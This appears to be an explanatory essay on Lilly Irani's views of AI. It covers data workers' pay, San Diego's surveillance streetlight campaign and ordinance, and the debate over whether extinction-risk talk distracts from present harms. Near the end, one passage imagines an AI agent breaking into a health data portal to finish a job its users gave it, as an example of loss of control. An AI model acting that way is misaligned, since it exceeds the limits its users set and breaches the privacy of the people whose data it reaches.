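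The surveyed workers' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for. The survey's organisers recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. Still, many respondents wanted to stay in the job if pay and conditions improved, because they could work from home around an illness, a disability or caring for a relative.

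Pay is much lower in poorer countries, though it should also be compared with local wages. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that workers there earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the $1.01 it gives as the country's average. But they averaged only about 12 hours a week on the platforms and made $58.76 a month, well under half the minimum wage of $147. Three in four depended on this income to pay their bills. The shortage of work must matter as much as the hourly rate to many of them.

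The closest match to Irani's argument about credit comes from Bangladesh. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, interviewed 34 people during eight months of fieldwork. They found that clients made workers sign non-disclosure agreements or forbade them to show finished work in their portfolios, so workers could not use their best jobs to win new ones. Yet many people in poorer communities regarded platform work as a prestigious technology job. The sample also included many web developers and graphic designers, so the study covers more than data work for AI.

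These studies describe the workers well but cannot show whether their number is rising or falling. AWU-CWA and TechEquity acknowledge that there is too little public data even to say how many workers there are.

### Who keeps it running

Some products also need people every day. Workers in India remotely helped the checkout run smoothly at Amazon's supposedly automated Go shops, an example of what critics call "fauxtomation". The amount of human work needed varies by product and changes as software improves.

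A simple formula shows why the trend can go either way. If V is the number of cases a system handles and f is the share its software cannot settle, people have to handle

H = V × f

Suppose a company scans a million receipts a month and its software fails on 10% of them, so people type out 100,000. If the failure rate drops to 2% and the number of receipts doubles, people type out 40,000. If the number of receipts instead grows tenfold because of the lower cost, they type out 200,000, twice as many as before the software improved. Irani's examples establish that the failure rate was well above zero, but the amount of human work also depends on the number of tasks.

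The Zurich study suggests that f has fallen sharply for sorting short texts. But new software can also create work for people. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the chatbot testing that the American workers described continues while customers are using the product. There was little need for this testing before chatbots existed.

In her 2026 chapter, Irani writes that data workers sometimes train AI and sometimes make up for its shortcomings. After the closure was announced, Kauffman wrote that the workers' labour "is still needed". Both are right about the present, but it doesn't follow that companies will need the same people, or as many of them, for the next generation of models.

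### What happens to jobs

AI could need many people to build and run it and still eliminate more jobs than it creates. Some of the people who build it expect this. In the American survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed they were training it to replace themselves. In her 2025 chapter, Irani quotes an engineer from the Tech Workers Coalition who compared being a programmer in 2020 to being a machinist in 1973, a good job that automation threatened.

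In her articles on microwork, Irani does not forecast total employment. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) go further and anticipate a future in which data technologies push human workers to the margins and make their work insecure, rather than replacing them. This describes many data workers' situation accurately, but it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to everyone else.

Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that some research supports forecasts of job losses. But it is hard to measure those losses by counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. The count may be too high, because blaming AI makes a company look better than blaming falling sales, or too low, because it leaves out jobs that companies never filled.

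Some employers cut jobs too soon. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had announced after introducing an AI voice bot, and admitted that it still needed the roles. The bank had said the bot was reducing calls, but the union said calls were rising and team leaders had to answer phones.

In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. It kept the assistant, and its total workforce continued to shrink. Siemiatkowski compared the new arrangement to Uber, with people logging in from home to take customers' calls and messages.

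## Which AI harms does she put first, and where does she stand on AI risk?

Irani does not seem to have ranked the harms of AI in print, so the best guide to her priorities is what she writes and campaigns about. Her most frequent subjects are surveillance and working conditions. Her main complaint about both is that companies and officials make the decisions before the people affected know there is anything to decide.

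### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016 San Diego installed more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and microphones. The city council approved them as an environmental project, and the city held no town halls about them until 2019, when the police were already using the footage. In a 2019 opinion piece for Voice of San Diego, Irani calls this "data creep", meaning that data collected for one purpose end up being used for others. One cause is that storing data costs money, so a company whose users don't cover that cost has a reason to find someone else who will pay for the data. She recalls that Google began using private emails to target advertisements.

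She concludes that the safest choice is not to collect data. A city that does collect data should show that it absolutely needs them, get the public's informed consent, let people opt out later and make sure that some don't benefit at the expense of many. People seem to have no practical way to opt out of a camera on a public street, so these conditions, taken literally, would rule out most such cameras.

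She was more accommodating a year later in a KPBS radio interview, *Electronic Privacy Rights Group Praises San Diego Surveillance Ordinances* (2020), saying the city should weigh safety against privacy case by case and use the least surveillance that achieves the goal. She also questioned the safety benefits, citing studies in which red-light cameras caused more accidents because drivers sped up to beat them. The research is more mixed, since these cameras tend to reduce side-on collisions but increase rear-end ones.

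Her better example concerns licence plate data that went to the Border Patrol. When reporters asked San Diego's police about it, the police said their supplier, Vigilant, had shared it. Vigilant then pointed to the part of the software where the department had itself chosen to share the data.

Irani and Alexander (2021) describe in *The Oversight Bloc* how residents organised against the streetlights. Khalid Alexander, a community organiser, went to a public forum in 2019 and found that everyone else in the room was a presenter. He called the Tech Workers Coalition, where Irani was an organiser, and about 30 groups soon formed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) SD Coalition.

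Officials found it harder to win arguments simply by knowing more than their critics when technology workers were involved. At one forum, a computer engineer got a police officer to admit that the cameras did film private property, which software then removed from the footage. Another technology worker read the city's contract with General Electric and found that the company owned the data and the city only subscribed to it.

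Irani had criticised hackathons in her book, but she ran one with students to build alarming examples of what the streetlights could do. Its most useful result was the group's unplanned discovery that the system was not delivering the data the city had expected to use for planning.

A journalist reported this in April 2020, shortly before the city proposed pandemic budget cuts that would have shortened library hours but spared the streetlights. The programme had a budget of $30 million over ten years and was already overspending, and the council refused to fund it. As with predictive policing in Los Angeles, cost seems to have mattered at least as much as civil liberties.

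In November 2020 the council unanimously approved an ordinance that the coalition had drafted. It required city departments to write a policy and an impact report for any surveillance technology and get the council's approval for it. It also created a Privacy Advisory Board to make recommendations. The board reserved seats for groups serving the communities under surveillance and excluded anyone with financial ties to companies selling the technology.

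The coalition later lost some of these gains. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, police unions objected to some of the rules on misuse, and the city did not apply the ordinance. In January 2024 the council exempted a long list of technologies, EFF (2024) reports. EFF later wrote that police had reportedly used license plate readers and smart streetlights at Comic-Con and Pride without the required approval, and had given plate data to federal agencies despite state and local restrictions.

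Irani and Alexander had warned that an advisory board might become a rubber stamp. That has not happened. The board recommended that the city reject the police's policy for this equipment, although it can only advise the city.

### AI at work

Irani's other main concern is how AI affects people's jobs and who has a say in it. When the Labor Center was planning its first conference on AI, she told UC San Diego that she wanted to hear what workers were seeing "on the shop floor" and to have their views reflected in the many AI bills before California's legislature.

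The UC San Diego Labor Center's conference, *Good Tech for Good Jobs* (2024), took place in December 2024. Its workshops covered discrimination by AI, employers' use of workers' data, bargaining over new technology, and hospitals' use of AI to move acute care into patients' homes. In March 2025 the centre held a focus group on AI with electricians from the union IBEW 569 (2025).

For Irani, surveillance is also a labour issue. Her message to colleagues, *Join Us at the Safety in Unity Conference* (Irani, 2025), announced a TRUST SD conference session on "surveillance and the working class fight" that she would lead with the Labor Center's executive director. The session fits her earlier criticism of Mechanical Turk, where access to work depended on a rating nobody could challenge.

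Academic unions and associations have raised similar worries about universities. In AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), a committee of the American professors' association warns that adopting AI uncritically could intensify academic work and eliminate jobs. UC-AFT's *Press Coverage* (2026) summarises research by the UC Faculty Association, which found that enrolment at the University of California has grown 28% since 2011 and that hiring of permanent full-time faculty has not kept pace. AI did not create this gap, which began long before ChatGPT, but administrators could now use AI to justify not closing it. These arguments and findings come from the associations, not from Irani.

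Environmental harms are less prominent in her work. Her comments to UC San Diego about lithium mining in California's Imperial Valley concern batteries, not AI. Her main point there is that communities and workers need data to "negotiate with strength".

### What she has said about extinction risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Irani seems to have made no public statement on either document, on extinction risk or on AI safety as a research field. It is unclear from her published work whether she rejects the risk, thinks others are better placed to discuss it, or has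 simply never been asked.

In the streetlight article, Irani accuses innovation enthusiasts of neglecting "vast social risks" and compares controlling data creep to controlling a black box that its designers cannot fully understand. Many AI safety researchers have a similar worry about AI models, but Irani is writing about who gets hold of people's data.

### The distraction argument

People close to Irani have taken a clear position on AI risk. One of them, Alex Hanna, made the distraction argument with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Hanna is director of research at DAIR, the institute that supports the Data Workers' Inquiry, and moderated the panel on AI hype where Irani spoke at the 2024 conference (UC San Diego Labor Center, *Program Schedule*, 2024).

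Hanna and Bender start with harms that already exist, among them wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by automated management systems, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that extinction from AI is a fantasy. In their view, language models produce fluent text but can't understand it or reason, and the papers that suggest otherwise come from companies that keep their training data secret. They also say that talk of extinction serves those companies. In the summer of 2023, for example, AI executives hinted at an apocalypse and left out existing problems in the "toothless voluntary commitments" they made to President Biden. Hanna and Bender want regulators to rely on peer-reviewed research into harms that people can already observe.

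The case for acting on existing harms is strong, and would be just as strong if extinction were a serious possibility. The claim about reasoning is hard to defend now that AI models prove new mathematical theorems. That does not make extinction likely, but it removes one of Hanna and Bender's main reasons for dismissing it. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger, since outsiders need access to check a company's claims whether its models are weak or powerful.

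The harms Irani prioritizes in her published work closely match those Hanna and Bender list. Like her, they write about badly paid data workers, and about employers who lay people off and rehire them for less to correct a machine's output. She also shares their suspicion of what companies say about their products. But she has not publicly called extinction risk a fantasy or a distraction, and someone could share all her priorities without believing it is either.

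### Whether one concern crowds out the other

The distraction argument depends on the claim that concern about extinction takes attention away from AI's other harms, which its supporters have rarely tested. Attention is limited, but concern about extinction could instead draw it from subjects unrelated to AI, or bring new readers to AI's other harms. In late 2023 someone who works in AI governance and leaned towards the extinction-risk side looked for evidence of distraction in policy, Google searches, social media followings and funding.

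The policy evidence is the most relevant because Hanna and Bender worry mainly about regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after the warnings about extinction but also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said this was because other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. Neither case shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both kinds of harm.

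The search data begin in January 2022 and allow a more formal test. News about AI can increase searches for extinction risk and for other harms at the same time, so a simple comparison would mislead. The analysis therefore held general interest in AI constant and estimated how searches for each of 14 topics, critics and organisations changed when searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary.

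Ten of the 14 showed no clear effect. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for Bender rose by 0.4, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Perhaps journalists covering the extinction warnings also called the critics for a reply. The estimates all assume that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, an assumption that is unlikely to hold. The number of people who look up a critic is also weak evidence of what regulators do.

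Funding did not stop either. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 (about $333,000 a year) and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023 ($550,000 a year). But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the second grant might not reflect a change of mood in the spring of 2023.

This evidence covers only the first months after the warnings and is weak in places, but it gives the distraction argument little support. It also suggests that the two sides disagree more about proof than about timing. Critics such as Hanna and Bender dismiss the risk of extinction because they think it is made up, not because it lies in the future.

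### Where the two concerns meet

Some remedies would serve both sides. Hanna and Bender object that nobody can test OpenAI's claims without seeing its data, and people who fear a dangerous model have the same reason to want outside inspection. San Diego's ordinance requires impact reports, advance approval and yearly reviews. A similar procedure could work for advanced AI models, though it would need new technical tests.

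The two groups disagree about other remedies. Some critics of present harms want companies to release their models openly so that outsiders can study them, while many people who worry about catastrophic misuse want to restrict such releases. A law that covered only the largest models would also not apply to licence plate readers.

The line between present and speculative harm can also be hard to draw. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a health data portal to finish a job its users had given it. That would be a present harm, close to the privacy breaches Irani warned about in San Diego. It would also be what many safety researchers worry about, software that pursues a task beyond the limits people meant to set. An agent could do this without being all-powerful, whereas Hanna and Bender write of "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue".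 Such a case would make loss of control a practical problem for regulators, but it would not show how likely extinction is.

### Who should steer AI

Irani wants power over AI to move from tech oligarchs to workers, as the title of her 2025 talk, *Who is Steering AI? From Tech Oligarchs to Worker Power*, indicates. Later that year, she spoke to researchers about how they could help in *Deepening Worker Power Over AI*, a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In the abstract, she draws on her work with Mechanical Turk workers, taxi and rideshare drivers, communities under surveillance and union members. She proposes four principles for researchers who want to support people acting together to shape AI: relationality, response-ability, accountability and generosity.

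In feminist science studies, "response-ability" means the capacity to respond to others, as distinct from following a rule about what one owes them. Irani's own projects suggest what the principles might mean in practice. She and Alexander write that the San Diego campaign's lasting gain was a set of relationships among people who trusted and could teach one another, which describes relationality well. Turkopticon became more accountable when its founders gave workers the deciding votes. The principles offer more guidance on how a researcher should behave than on what to do when two groups of workers want different things.

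*From Tech Lash to Tech Fash* (Huber, Reynolds-Cuéllar et al., 2025), a four-page workshop outline that Irani co-wrote with 10 others, uses much harsher language. The title borrows Tamara Kneese's phrase for the shift from the "techlash", the public backlash against technology companies, to what the paper calls "a techno-fascist oligarchy". The paper doesn't try to prove that this label fits. Its more useful point is that computing suffers from "presentism", a fixation on the new that makes people forget how earlier computing professionals resisted harmful systems.

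*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) mentions a group called Computer People for Peace, which protested against the Vietnam War at computing conferences.

The outline is also evidence that Irani cares about more than present harms, because its warning about the increasing power of an oligarchy is partly about the future. The danger it describes comes from a small group of people controlling the technology, not from the technology escaping everyone's control, as in the extinction statement.

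### What workers can do for people outside the workplace

Workers can help outsiders because they often learn of a danger first. The San Diego coalition needed someone who could read an AI contract, and the public may need employees to reveal that a company has ignored a safety test. Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces and found that many faced unstable jobs and divided workplaces. American unions usually have to win recognition one company at a time, and immigrants whose visas depend on their employer take a greater risk by speaking out. Sum and colleagues also cite research showing that engineers who build one component of a system can feel cut off from its effects on other people. The interviewees had all chosen to organise, so the study cannot show how many of their colleagues would do the same.

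Workers may also want something that harms outsiders. Police unions, for example, helped delay the surveillance ordinance that Irani had campaigned for. Employees of AI companies often own shares, which gives them a financial reason to want their companies to move quickly.

In November 2025 Waymo announced that it would bring driverless taxis to San Diego the following year. United Taxi Workers San Diego, whose board included Irani in 2024, objected. *Roadblocks Mount to Waymo Coming to San Diego* (Nikolewski, 2025) reports that the union's president, Mikhail Hussein, said many drivers would lose their main source of income. *Robotaxis could see 'public backlash' amid job loss fears, study says* (The Star, 2026) reports that the region's transit board passed a resolution against the expansion in January 2026 and filed a protest with the state regulator asking for some local control. These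 are the positions of the union and the transit board, and Irani's seat on the union's board does not show that she shares them.

The drivers' fear is reasonable, since Uber and Lyft alone provide work for more than 800,000 Californians. But Waymo says its cars have one-eleventh as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, and one-thirteenth as many that injure pedestrians. The company has an interest in these figures, and they come from other cities. If they are even roughly right, keeping the cars out would protect drivers' incomes but leave pedestrians less safe.

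The transit system's taxi committee also wanted communities to have a vote on driverless cars. That would be fairer than a veto for drivers, because passengers and pedestrians could take part, and it is closer to what Irani helped build with the surveillance ordinance. A community vote works when the people at risk live in the city that makes the decision. But an AI model that could cause a catastrophe would endanger people in every country, and if one company's staff refused to build it, a competitor's staff still might.
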